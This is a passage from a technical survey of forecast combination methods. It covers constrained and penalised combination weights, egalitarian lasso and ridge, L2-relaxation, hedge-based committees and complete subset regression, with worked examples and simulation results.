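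The ranking among the constrained sets is approximate, because it assumes that the constrained weights are, on average, as close to the true weights as the constraint permits. In the running example with c = 0.8, the true weights are in the convex set, so this assumption implies no bias. But with 20 periods, cutting estimates above 1 back to 1 lowers the first weight's average from 0.78 to about 0.75. Weights closer to the true ones also don't always give less bias for a particular set of forecasts, since errors in different weights can cancel.

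#### Variance

Proposition 2 gives an exact ordering for three of the six sets. The combined forecast varies most from record to record when the regression has free weights and an intercept, less with free weights alone, and least with the sum-to-one constraint, though ties are possible. For the other three sets, the proposition gives only the upper bounds in the table, which come from the largest weights each set allows.

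These bounds can be very loose. Suppose ten forecasts all equal 2, so Q is 40. The bound is 400 for the zero-to-one set and 40 for the convex set, but every convex combination equals 2, so its variance is zero. The same is true of combinations from the sum-to-one set, which has no finite bound. A smaller bound for one set therefore doesn't show that its forecasts vary less than another's.

Zou and colleagues derive similar bounds for the MSFE, including a version in which the forecasts are random. These bounds support the general idea that constraints limit the damage from badly estimated weights, but a forecaster can't use them to determine which set will have the lowest MSFE.

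#### Uniqueness

The first four sets give a single best solution if no forecast in the record is an exact weighted sum of the others. This condition always fails when there are more forecasts than periods. Solvers still return weights then, but two solvers may return different weights that fit equally well. The unit-norm set needs a further condition because its allowed weights lie on the surface of a sphere, where two distant points can be equally good. The eigenvector method also needs a rule for choosing the sign, because reversing the sign of every weight doesn't change the squared result.

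### Zou and colleagues' simulations

The simulated target is a weighted sum of 42 predictors plus noise with variance 1, with 10,000 observations. The predictors are either normal or heavy-tailed, and either correlated or not. Each candidate model uses only a few of them. The models use separate groups of four predictors in some designs, giving 10 or 11 candidates, and overlapping groups in others, giving 36 or 38. In half of the 16 designs, two of the predictors don't appear in any model.

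The table gives the MSFE of regression weights on test data for six of the designs in which the models together use all the predictors meant for them.

| Predictors | Groups | Free | Sum-to-one | Zero-to-one | Convex | Unit-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | separate | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 | 3.85 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | overlapping | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 6.60 | 2.92 |
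| Normal, correlated | separate | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 1.76 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | separate | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | overlapping | 483 | 397 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | overlapping | 60.0 | 154 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The zero-to-one set is best or tied for best in 13 of the 16 designs. The convex set does badly with normal predictors because of how the simulation constructs the candidates. When the groups are separate and uncorrelated, each model forecasts a different part of the target, and the right combination adds the parts with a weight of about 1 on each. Weights that sum to one can't do that unless large negative weights on unimportant forecasts offset the rest, which is probably why the sum-to-one set does so much better than the convex one.

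Most economic forecasters try to predict the whole target, so their forecasts already have roughly the right size. I would therefore not take these results as evidence against the convex set for surveys or for a central bank's finished forecasts. The results matter more for small regressions on separate groups of predictors, because each regression's forecast may capture only part of the movement in the target.

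The case for non-negative weights is stronger in the heavy-tailed designs. In the fifth row, free weights have a mean squared error of 8.0 on the fitting data and 483 on the test data. Zou and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. With 10,000 rows and 38 weights, ordinary estimation error would be tiny, so a few extreme observations must be responsible. The predictors follow a distribution with infinite variance, which also makes the exact figures unreliable.

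The simulations also don't test the constraints on short records, where they should help most. By the simple N/T rule, estimating free weights from 80 quarters would add 125 times as much error as estimating them from 10,000 observations.

The constraints also produced the expected zeros. Between 9% and 75% of the weights were zero in the zero-to-one set, and between 40% and 89% in the convex set. But up to 22% were also zero in the unit-norm set, where the theory predicts none, so very small weights were probably counted as zero.

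#### Choosing a set

Zou and colleagues suggest two ways to choose among the sets. The first is Bayesian and bases the choice on the forecaster's beliefs about the weights. Someone who thinks any weight is possible, with moderate values more likely than extreme ones, would use free weights. Someone who considers every convex combination equally plausible would use the convex set. This makes the forecaster's assumptions explicit, but it doesn't use past data to choose the constraint.

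The second way uses the data to choose the constraint. It splits the observations at random into three equal parts, fits the candidate models on the first, and learns weights on the second under each constraint. It then calculates the absolute errors on the third and picks the constraint that gives the shortest prediction interval. The half-length of a 90% interval is roughly the 90th percentile of these absolute errors.

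With 60 observations, the third part has 20 errors, and the procedure compares only the second-largest error under each constraint. One unusual quarter could therefore determine which constraint is chosen. Random splitting also lets later data affect earlier forecasts. For a time series, I would split by date and compare average squared errors, as in the inner exercise described earlier. The simulations don't test either method of choosing.

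### Should forecasters allow negative weights?

In his 1996 article on stacking, Breiman combined regression trees of different sizes, and also linear regressions of different kinds, and found that requiring non-negative weights was important for accuracy. Models fitted to the same data tend to make similar errors, and unconstrained weights are most unstable when errors are similar.

Radchenko and colleagues agree that setting negative weights to zero often helps, but they argue that zero is an arbitrary limit. They propose a limit below zero, such as −0.1, which allows slightly negative weights but prevents extreme weights. In one of their examples, three forecasts have error variances of 1, 3 and 5, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. The MSFEs below assume that the forecaster knows these variances and correlations.

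| Limit | Weights | MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62, −0.20, −0.42 | 0.46 |
| No weight below −0.1 | 1.20, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.73 |
| Absolute weights add up to at most 1.2 | 1.10, 0.00, −0.10 | 0.82 |
| No negative weights | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

Relaxing the constraint slightly recovers half of the possible gain. The example favours negative weights because the forecasts differ greatly in accuracy but make very similar errors. By contrast, most forecasters in the US survey that Elliott and Liao studied had similar error variances.

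Radchenko and colleagues choose the limit by learning weights under several limits on the earlier part of the record, comparing the MSFEs on the later part, and averaging the results over different dividing dates. Using the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters, they report that the gain over the simple average can exceed 20% for unemployment and 10% for inflation, and can reach 20% for GDP growth. In many cases the best limit was not zero, and a slightly looser limit could improve on the zero limit by more than 10%. These are best-case figures, so a typical gain is likely to be smaller.

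*Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (Beck, Kozbur and Wolf, 2023) also allows negative weights. Its *hedged random forest* learns weights for 500 trees instead of averaging them equally, using their average errors and a covariance matrix estimated with shrinkage. The weights sum to one and their absolute values sum to at most 2, so the negative weights total at most 0.5 in absolute value.

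Beck and colleagues test the hedged forest on 14 data sets with 8,192 to 40,768 observations each. They train each forest on 200 to 5,000 observations, test it on the rest, and repeat this 100 times. They report that the hedged forest improves on the ordinary one, especially with smaller training sets. The result is notable because the usual optimal-weight formula cannot be applied with 500 trees and 200 observations.

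Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for economic forecasting. First, the main comparison is with equal weights, so it doesn't separate the benefit of negative weights from the benefits of unequal weights and a better covariance matrix. Second, none of the data are time series. Beck and colleagues expect time series to need larger samples for a similar chance of beating the simple average, and they note that macroeconomic records are short and often contain breaks.

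Their use of training errors is reasonable for 500 trees grown in the same way. They argue that it doesn't matter if these errors are too small, because multiplying all the errors by the same number leaves the weights unchanged. This argument fails for models of different flexibility, such as the four-quarter average and the cubic curve in the earlier example, where the cubic's training errors were all zero.

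For a short record of finished forecasts, I would start with non-negative weights that add up to one. Each forecast with a negative weight adds roughly 1/T to the estimation error, where T is the number of periods, so a 3% gain needs more than about 33 periods to outweigh the added error, and a 1% gain more than about 100. If the same forecast would get a negative weight at most past dates, even after correcting for bias, a lower limit of −0.1 or −0.2 on the weights is worth testing on past data. For a limit of −0.1, the algorithm changes only slightly: it adds 0.1 to every weight, solves for non-negative values that add up to 1 + 0.1N, where N is the number of forecasts, and then subtracts 0.1 from each.

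## Penalties that pull weights towards equality or towards zero

A lower limit of −0.1 forbids a weight of −0.11 but has no effect on a weight of −0.09. A penalty is a softer constraint. It allows any weights, but the further they are from a chosen centre, the more they have to improve the fit to be worth using. The second stage minimises

(1/T) Σ (yₜ − w₁f₁ₜ − … − w_N f_Nₜ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ − aᵢ|^q

where aᵢ is the centre for forecast i, λ is the strength of the penalty and q sets its shape. *Ridge* regression uses squared distances (q = 2), and the *lasso* uses absolute distances (q = 1). Both normally have a centre of zero. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, move the centre to 1/N and call the results the *egalitarian ridge* and the *egalitarian lasso*. They add up the squared errors instead of averaging them, so their λ is T times as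 large for the same effect.

### Zero or 1/N

In the running example, suppose the two forecasts have variances of 3.2 and 3.7 and a covariance of 3.0, with every series measured from its own average, and that a regression with free weights gives the optimal values of 0.78 and 0.22. The table shows how ridge penalties change these weights when the true variances and covariances are known.

| λ | Weights, centre 0 | MSFE | Weights, centre ½ | MSFE |
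|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.956 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.956 |
| 0.1 | 0.71, 0.27 | 0.959 | 0.72, 0.27 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.35 | 1.049 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.20, 0.19 | 2.163 | 0.51, 0.48 | 1.018 |
| No limit | 0, 0 | 4.111 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.025 |

Both penalties first bring the two weights closer together, but the choice of centre matters more as λ grows. A heavy penalty centred on ½ leads to the simple average, whereas one centred on zero shrinks both weights towards zero, so the combined forecast becomes the target's historical mean, or zero if the regression has no intercept. A light pull towards zero can still help when the forecasts are noisy, for the same reason that the best weights in an earlier example added up to 0.89.

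Pulling weights towards zero also makes sense when zero weights give a good default forecast. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) deals with forecasts of totals and their parts, which have to agree. If the indirect forecasts get zero weight, what remains is the standard method of adding up the forecasts of the parts. The paper compares pulling weights towards zero with pulling them towards equality.

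If the weights must add up to one, ridge gives the same answer whether it pulls them towards zero or towards 1/N, as Shi, Su and Xie (2020) point out in *L2-Relaxation*. This is because the sum of squared weights then differs from the sum of squared deviations from 1/N only by a constant. In the running example, the weight on the first forecast becomes (0.7 + λ)/(0.9 + 2λ), which is halfway to equality at λ = 0.45 but never reaches it.

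The egalitarian lasso does reach equal weights. With the same constraint, its first weight is (0.7 − λ)/0.9 for λ up to 0.25, and exactly ½ for larger λ.

An ordinary lasso penalty has no effect on weights that must be non-negative and add up to one, because their absolute values also add up to one and the penalty is constant. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) makes this point about combining 90 forecasts of stock-market risk, and uses ridge instead. If the weights must add up to one but can be negative, the lasso penalises only the negative ones. In the running example with c = 1.1, it moves the second weight from −0.33 to zero as λ rises to 0.1, and raising λ further has no effect.

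### Why the lasso picks one of several similar forecasts

Suppose two forecasts are nearly the same and their weights should sum to 0.8. The lasso penalty is 0.8λ whether the weights are 0.4 and 0.4 or 0.8 and 0. The ridge penalty is 0.32λ for the even split and 0.64λ for the uneven one. Ridge therefore pulls the two weights towards each other, while under the lasso small differences in past fit determine the split.

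For example, take two forecasts with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, whose covariances with the outcome are 0.80 and 0.79. With free weights and λ = 0.8, the lasso gives them weights of 0.40 and 0. Swapping the covariances swaps the weights. A difference of 0.01 in an estimated covariance is well within the sampling error of any economic record, so which forecast the lasso keeps is largely a matter of luck. Ridge with the same λ gives weights of 0.29 and 0.28.

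Schulz, Setzer and Balla, in *Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination*, warn that the lasso can overfit when records are short and many accurate forecasts are highly correlated. An *elastic net*, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, handles similar forecasts better.

### Discarding most forecasts and averaging the rest

Diebold and Shin wanted a method that drops poor or redundant forecasts, as the lasso does, but shrinks the others towards equality. Their *partially egalitarian lasso* has two penalties, one on the distance of each weight from zero and one on its distance from 1/k, where k is the number of forecasts with non-zero weights. This objective is hard to minimise because k jumps whenever a weight reaches zero. They therefore split it into two steps:

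1. Run an ordinary lasso and keep the k forecasts with non-zero weights.
2. Refit the weights on those k forecasts with an egalitarian ridge or lasso, or just average them.

The egalitarian fits need no special software. The forecaster subtracts the simple average from the outcome, runs an ordinary ridge or lasso regression of the difference on the forecasts, and adds 1/N (1/k in step 2) to each coefficient. The regression should have no intercept, and the forecasts do not need standardising because they are in the same units.

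Diebold and Shin tested the methods on euro-area growth forecasts from the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They kept the 23 forecasters who replied most often between 1999 and 2016, filled in the missing forecasts, and learned the weights from at most 20 quarters at a time. The test covers 65 quarters. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSFE.

| Combination | Forecasters used, on average | RMSE | How the setting was chosen |
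|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 23 | 1.50 | No setting |
| Ridge | 23 | 1.51 | Best in the test period |
| Lasso | 2.7 | 1.52 | Best in the test period |
| Egalitarian ridge or lasso | 23 | 1.50 | Best in the test period |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 3.0 | 1.40 | Best in the test period |
| Four most accurate forecasters, last 20 quarters | 4 | 1.41 | Best in the test period |
| Best average of up to six, last 20 quarters | 1.8 | 1.44 | Past data |
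| Best average of up to six, last 1 to 40 quarters | 1.4 | 1.38 | Past data |

Shrinking all 23 weights towards equality only matched the simple average, even with the best of 200 penalties chosen with hindsight. The partially egalitarian lasso had an MSFE about 13% lower, and all three versions of its second step gave the same RMSE. The best penalty in that step was so heavy that the remaining forecasters got practically equal weights. Diebold and Shin's rule is therefore to discard most forecasters and average the rest.

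The methods in the last three rows apply this rule directly, without a penalty. The "best average" methods try all 145,498 groups of up to six forecasters and use the one whose average did best in the past. Elliott suggested the same approach in earlier work on subsets.

This evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. The one-sided Diebold-Mariano test against the simple average gives a p-value of 0.15 for the partially egalitarian lasso and 0.11 for the method in the last row. That method also uses only 1.4 forecasters on average, over a window of about two quarters, so it mostly follows whoever did best very recently. With such short windows, the exact date when each outcome becomes known matters. The tests also use revised GDP figures, which nobody had at the time.

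The lasso also did not simply pick the best forecasters. In 25 of the 65 quarters, it selected the forecaster with the second-worst record over the whole period. Such a forecaster can still be useful if its errors offset those of others. But averaging the three forecasters that the lasso ranked highest gave an RMSE of 1.45, against 1.41 for the three with the lowest past errors.

Some later work averages forecasts directly. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) replicates the egalitarian methods on forecasts of stock-market volatility. Because these methods mostly amount to equal-weighted averages, it then uses simple averages, with considerable success. For probability forecasts, where the partially egalitarian penalty is generally infeasible, *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) searches over small groups of forecasters.

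Averaging the forecasts that a lasso selects can work badly when forecasts differ more. Schulz and colleagues simulated 500 designs with 8 to 16 forecasts and 30 to 70 periods of data. The worst forecast's error variance was two to five times the best one's, and the error correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The average MSFE was 1.317 for the simple average, 1.231 for a lasso followed by averaging, 0.772 for unpenalised optimal weights and 0.725 for the egalitarian lasso. In these designs, the optimal weights are often far from equal and sometimes negative, so averaging the selected forecasts loses most of the gain from optimal weighting. Survey forecasters' error variances are usually much more similar.

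### Egalitarian committees

In *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees*, Su (2021) solves the two-penalty problem differently, by fixing the number of forecasters in advance, which removes the jump in k. For each committee size from 1 to N, an optimiser chooses the members and their weights together. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and a ridge penalty pulls them towards one over the committee's size. A *hedge algorithm* then averages the committees' forecasts, reducing a committee's weight exponentially as its squared errors accumulate.

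Su applied this to 21 forecasters of euro-area growth from the ECB survey, using data from 2012 to 2020. Each round's outcome arrives two rounds later, so the main version updates the committees' weights with that delay. It performed about as well as the simple average until early 2020 and better during the pandemic recession. The forecasters' errors had correlations of around 0.995, which left little to gain in normal times.

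The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the data arise. If the forecaster's initial guess of the largest squared error is right, the combination's average squared error exceeds the best committee's by at most

3 × largest squared error × √(ln N / T)

With 21 committees and the 16 quarters in the main test, this limit is 1.3 times the largest squared error, so it rules nothing out. It would take about 2,700 quarters for the limit to fall to a tenth of the largest squared error. The case for using the method in economics therefore depends on its past performance, which so far covers one recession.

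### L2-relaxation for more forecasts than periods

With more forecasts than periods, many sets of weights meet the condition for optimal weights exactly in the record, giving every candidate's error the same covariance with the combination's error, and most of them fit noise. Shi and colleagues relax the condition and choose the most equal weights that come close enough to satisfying it. Their *L2-relaxation* minimises

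½ Σ wᵢ²

subject to the weights adding up to one and every candidate's covariance with the combination's error lying within τ of a common value. The procedure chooses that common value along with the weights. There is always exactly one solution, even when the covariance matrix has no inverse.

In the running example, the two covariances differ by 0.7 − 0.9w when the first forecast has weight w. This gap shrinks steadily from 0.25 to zero as w rises from 0.5 (equal weights) to about 0.78 (the optimal weight).

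The method allows a gap of up to 2τ, so the first weight is (0.7 − 2τ)/0.9, or 0.67 when τ is 0.05. When τ is 0.125 or more, the result is the simple average.

The theory assumes that the forecasts fall into a few groups and that, apart from some individual noise, the covariance between two forecasts' errors depends only on which groups they belong to. The best weights are then equal within each group, so a hundred forecasts in two groups need only two distinct weights. The forecaster doesn't have to know the groups in advance. As the numbers of forecasts and periods grow, the estimated weights approach the ones the forecaster would use if the groups were known, provided that no group is too small.

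Suppose many small regressions forecast a target, and only one of the available predictors matters. The regressions that include it form one group and the rest form another. In large samples, the best combination averages the first group and gives the second zero weight, which is Diebold and Shin's rule. If all the forecasts belong to one group, the best combination is the simple average.

The next table gives Shi and colleagues' simulated MSFEs, excluding unavoidable noise, which would add 1 to every figure. Both the lasso and the ridge shrink the weights towards 1/N.

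| Periods | Forecasts | Groups | Groups known | Simple average | Lasso | Ridge | L2-relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 0.312 | 0.891 | 0.402 | 1.253 | 0.342 |
| 100 | 200 | 4 | 0.175 | 3.707 | 0.289 | 1.054 | 0.256 |
| 200 | 300 | 6 | 0.077 | 4.469 | 0.139 | 0.386 | 0.102 |

With 50 periods and the noise included, L2-relaxation has an MSFE 29% below the simple average's. It also performs well when members of a group differ somewhat, scoring 0.443 in that version of the first design, against 1.055 for the lasso.

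The comparison with ridge is less fair. A heavy enough ridge penalty reproduces the simple average, so ridge could have matched the average's score of 0.891 instead of scoring 1.253. But the largest penalty allowed was 1, which adds only 2 to error variances of more than 25. The simulated data also contain, by design, the groups that the method looks for. The US survey forecasters in Elliott and Liao's study have similar variances and positive correlations throughout, so they look more like one group than several.

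### Learning from current forecasts as well as past ones

All these methods learn only from past errors. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also use how far each new forecast is from the others. In its simplest form, their method minimises

Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − f̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where f̄ is the simple average of the current forecasts and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The centre sᵢ is a weight based on past accuracy, calculated as if every pair of forecasters had the same error correlation. Other versions take the logarithm of the first term or measure the distance from sᵢ differently. The final forecast averages six versions.

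If all five forecasters in the earlier panel of 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4 and 6.1 have equally good records, setting λ = 1 reduces the outlier's weight from 0.20 to 0.03 and gives a combined forecast of 2.19. The combined forecast is 2.46 with λ = 10 and approaches the mean of 2.8 as λ grows. The largest weight goes to 2.4, although 2.0 is the middle forecast, because the method measures distance from the mean, which the outlier has pulled up.

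The first test uses sales forecasts for 154 Walmart series from the 2020 M5 competition. The method learns from 21 days of forecasts by the top 5 to 50 teams and predicts the next seven days. Its scaled RMSE is 2.3% to 6.2% lower than the simple average's, depending on the number of teams, with p-values of 0.001 or less. The teams are ranked by the competition's final results, which a forecaster wouldn't have had in advance, but this applies to all the combinations.

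The second test uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with forecasts for the current and the next quarter.

| Target | Reduction in scaled RMSE, both horizons | p-value | Reduction, next quarter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | 4.1% | 0.078 | 3.5% |
| Change in unemployment | 5.7% | 0.020 | 5.1% |
| Consumer price inflation | 2.5% | 0.005 | 0.3% |

*Gains over the simple average.*

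Trimmed and winsorised means, which use only the current forecasts, gained less than 1% on these targets. Most methods that used only past accuracy did worse than the simple average. Using both current forecasts and past accuracy therefore seems to matter, although a few pandemic quarters may strongly influence the GDP and unemployment results.

The tests also show that pulling weights towards the wrong value can make forecasts less accurate. In the sales data, stacking with an ordinary ridge penalty, which pulls unconstrained weights towards zero, had errors 24% to 554% higher than the simple average's. In the US survey, its errors were 43% to 72% higher on average across the two horizons, though it was the best method for next-quarter unemployment.

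The method also needs only a summary of each forecaster's past accuracy, so it can handle a changing panel. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) criticises other methods, including the partially egalitarian lasso, for implicitly treating the panel as fixed.

### Setting the penalty on a short record

The simplest kind of shrinkage moves the estimated weights a share h of the way towards equality:

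w = h/N + (1 − h)ŵ

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses this form and lets the data choose h. Let V be the MSFE added by estimating the weights and G the MSFE added by using the simple average. If the estimated weights are right on average, the blend adds

(1 − h)²V + h²G

which is lowest at h = V/(V + G). In the running example with 20 periods, V is 0.053 and G is 0.069, so the best h is 0.43. The expected MSFE is then 0.986, compared with 1.009 for the estimated weights and 1.025 for the simple average. The blend helps most where neither alternative is clearly better.

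A moderate error in h, such as 0.2 from the best value, adds only 0.005 to the MSFE. But a short record may not show which end of the range is better. For example, when the true optimal weights are compared with the simple average on 20 validation quarters, the true gap in MSFE is 0.069, but the estimate's sampling error is about 0.12, so the simple average would look better in about 28% of records.

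In an example with 14 forecasts and 60 periods, Schulz and colleagues show that cross-validation chose too little shrinkage, moving the weights 58% of the way to their target when nearly 80% would have been best. The mistake raised the MSFE by less than 2%, from 0.734 to 0.747. Mistakes do more harm in methods that discard forecasts, because a small change in the penalty can replace one forecaster with another.

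Sometimes the chosen penalty is the largest one tested. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) tests four penalties, from 0.1 to 100, that pull the weights on trading signals towards equality. Performance improved with every increase and ended just below that of equal weights. The egalitarian ridge penalty also reached the top of its range in Diebold and Shin's test. When this happens, a forecaster should extend the range once, then use the simple average if the chosen penalty is again the largest.

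Averaging over several settings limits the damage from a noisy choice. Su chose among 200 penalties using only one validation quarter, but the hedge algorithm spread the risk across committees. Su and colleagues used eight validation quarters and averaged six versions of their method.

With fewer than about 20 validation errors, it may be better to set the penalty from a prior belief. A ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming that the weights are normally distributed around the centre. In the objective with average squared errors,

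λ = error variance / (T × variance of the weights around the centre)

If the error variance is 1 and the forecaster expects the best weights to differ from 1/N by about 0.1, λ is 5 with 20 periods and 1.25 with 80. If the weights add up to one and the estimated variances and covariance equal the true ones, the first weight in the running example would be 0.52 after 20 periods and 0.57 after 80. The penalty gets weaker as the number of periods grows, and the weights don't jump because of one unusual validation quarter.

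## Averaging regressions over all subsets of a fixed size

Penalties limit estimation error in the weights on finished forecasts. Complete subset regression (CSR) instead works on raw predictors, and limits estimation error by keeping each regression small and averaging many of them. The forecaster chooses only the subspace dimension k and learns no combination weights. *Complete subset regressions* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2013) proposed the following procedure for K predictors.

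1. Choose k, between 1 and K.
2. For every possible group of k predictors, regress the target on an intercept and the previous period's values of those predictors.
3. Put the latest values of the predictors into each regression to get a forecast.
4. Take the simple average of all the forecasts.

With 12 predictors and k = 3, there are 220 regressions. Setting k to 1 gives the simple average of 12 single-predictor forecasts, and setting it to 12 gives one regression on all 12 predictors. To forecast several periods ahead, the forecaster lags the predictors by that many periods in step 2. Many economic applications keep the target's own latest value in every regression and vary only the other predictors. *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2017) is one example.

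The number of regressions grows very fast, reaching about 17 trillion with 100 predictors and k = 10. A computer that ran 100,000 regressions a second would need more than five years to produce one forecast, so the forecaster has to sample the regressions or screen the predictors first.

### The average as a single regression

Each regression's forecast is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the predictors, with a weight of zero on those it leaves out. The average of the forecasts has the same form, so CSR amounts to a single set of K coefficients. Theorem 1 of Elliott and colleagues relates them to the coefficients from the full regression on all K predictors. In large samples,

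CSR coefficients = Λ × full-regression coefficients

The K × K matrix Λ depends on k and on the variances and covariances of the predictors, but not on the target. The matrix below is Λ for three predictors and k = 1, where vᵢ is the variance of predictor i and cᵢⱼ is the covariance of predictors i and j.

| CSR coefficient on | Full coefficient 1 | Full coefficient 2 | Full coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
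| Predictor 1 | 1/3 | c₁₂/(3v₁) | c₁₃/(3v₁) |
| Predictor 2 | c₁₂/(3v₂) | 1/3 | c₂₃/(3v₂) |
| Predictor 3 | c₁₃/(3v₃) | c₂₃/(3v₃) | 1/3 |

The first row comes from the regression on predictor 1 alone. The coefficient in that regression includes part of the effect of the two omitted predictors, which econometricians call *omitted-variable bias*. Predictor 1 has a coefficient of zero in the other two regressions, so averaging divides its coefficient from the first regression by three.

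For example, suppose three predictors each have a variance of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. If the full regression gives coefficients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, CSR with k = 1 gives 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10. With k = 2, it gives 0.31, 0.07 and 0.20. The second predictor's coefficient changes sign because it usually moves with the first predictor, which has a large positive coefficient. A penalty that shrank each coefficient separately couldn't change its sign.

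If the predictors are all uncorrelated, there is no omitted-variable bias, so a predictor has the same coefficient in every regression that includes it. It appears in k/K of the regressions (55 of 220 when K is 12 and k is 3), so CSR multiplies every full-regression coefficient by k/K. Ridge regression also multiplies every coefficient by a common factor when the predictors also have equal variances.

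### The best subset size

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how strong the predictors are. Suppose they are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the noise in the target has variance σ². With T periods of data, each coefficient in the full regression has a standard error of about σ/√T. Let bⱼ be the true coefficient on predictor j divided by this standard error. The sum of the squared bⱼ, S, measures the total strength of the signal.

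CSR multiplies each estimate by k/K. Its error for predictor j is therefore k/K times the estimation error, minus (1 − k/K)bⱼ. The estimation error has a variance of 1 in these units, so adding up the expected squared errors over all K predictors gives

loss = (k/K)²K + (1 − k/K)²S

The first term is variance, which rises with k, and the second is squared bias, which falls. This loss adds loss × σ²/T to the MSFE, so with 100 periods a loss of 4 raises the MSFE by 4% of the noise variance. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

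k = KS/(K + S)

The minimum loss is also KS/(K + S). With ten predictors and S = 4, the best k is close to 3, where the loss is 2.86. The full regression has a loss of 10, and using no predictors has a loss of 4.

| Signal S | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.75 | 4.99 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.34 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 3.50 | 5.26 | 10 |
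| 20 | 20.00 | 16.30 | 13.20 | 10.70 | 7.50 | 6.70 | 10 |

*Loss with ten uncorrelated predictors.*

When the signal is weak, a k that is one too high or too low does little harm. Using a small k for strong predictors does more. With S = 20, k = 2 is worse than the full regression. Each small regression captures only part of the target's movement, so the average forecast moves too little. Zou and colleagues' simulations had the same problem when weights on partial forecasts had to add up to one.

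To use the formula, the forecaster needs a value for S, which can come from a belief about how much the predictors could explain. If their true R² is 2% and there are 250 quarters of data, S is 250 × 0.02/0.98, or about 5, and with 12 predictors the best k is between 3 and 4. For a given R², S grows with the length of the record, so a longer record justifies a larger k.

Another source is the full regression's F-statistic for all K slopes together. Its expected value is roughly 1 + S/K, which turns the formula into

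k = K(1 − 1/F)

An F of 1.4 with ten predictors gives 2.86 again, and an F below 1 suggests using no predictors. But when the true S is 4, the estimate of S has a standard deviation of about 6. The F-statistic can therefore be used to detect a strong signal, but it is too noisy for choosing between k = 1 and k = 4.

Theorem 2 of Elliott and colleagues extends the loss formula to correlated predictors. It assumes that observations are independent and that the true coefficients are only a few standard errors from zero, since large coefficients shouldn't be shrunk. The forecaster estimates the predictors' covariance matrix, assumes values for the bⱼ, and calculates the loss for each k. With ten predictors and covariances estimated from stock market data, Elliott and colleagues found that the loss was lowest when k was about 2, 3 or 4 for each signal strength they tried.

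### Correlated predictors and the comparison with ridge

Omitted-variable bias can be useful for forecasting, even though it makes it harder to isolate a predictor's own effect. Take two predictors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and set k = 1. CSR multiplies the sum of the two full-regression coefficients by 0.95 and the difference between them by 0.05. Because the predictors usually move together, the sum is estimated well, but the estimated difference is mostly error unless the record is long.

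Ridge also shrinks the difference more than the sum, but less sharply. A ridge penalty that keeps 0.95 of the sum keeps half of the difference. A penalty large enough to cut the difference to 0.05 of its original size would also halve the sum.

This helps CSR only if the signal is in the predictors' common movement. The next table applies Theorem 2 to eight predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.75. In one case, every bⱼ is 1. In the other, four are 3 and four are −3, so the target depends on differences between the predictors.

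| Method | All coefficients equal | Half positive, half negative |
|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 50.0 | 18.0 |
| CSR, k = 1 | 3.01 | 17.5 |
| CSR, k = 2 | 1.55 | 13.7 |
| CSR, k = 4 | 2.32 | 8.01 |
| CSR, k = 6 | 4.57 | 6.01 |
| Full regression | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 1.80 | 6.01 |

In the first case, regressions on two predictors do best and beat ridge regression at every penalty. In the second, they do much worse than the full regression, and the best complete subset regression ties with the best ridge regression. If theory suggests that a difference between two predictors matters, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, the forecaster should include that difference as a predictor.

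Elliott and colleagues made a similar comparison for eight predictors with equal coefficients. With k = 1, CSR mostly did worse than ridge at correlations below 0.6 but beat every ridge penalty above 0.85. With k = 2, it beat every penalty at correlations above 0.6. With k = 4, it beat every penalty at correlations below 0.5, except that it tied when the predictors were uncorrelated, because k/K = ½ is then exactly the best amount of shrinkage.

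CSR also has a practical advantage over ridge regression that doesn't depend on the correlations. Its forecasts stay the same when a predictor's units change, for instance from per cent to basis points, whereas ridge forecasts change unless the forecaster standardises the predictors first.

### Simulations with eight predictors

Elliott and colleagues then simulated 100 observations with eight predictors, 25,000 times for each design. They compared CSR with ridge, the lasso, the elastic net, bagging and Bayesian model averaging. *Bagging* refits a regression to many resampled versions of the data, keeps only predictors with large enough t-statistics each time, and averages the forecasts. *Bayesian model averaging* weights the regressions on all possible subsets by their estimated probability of being the true model.

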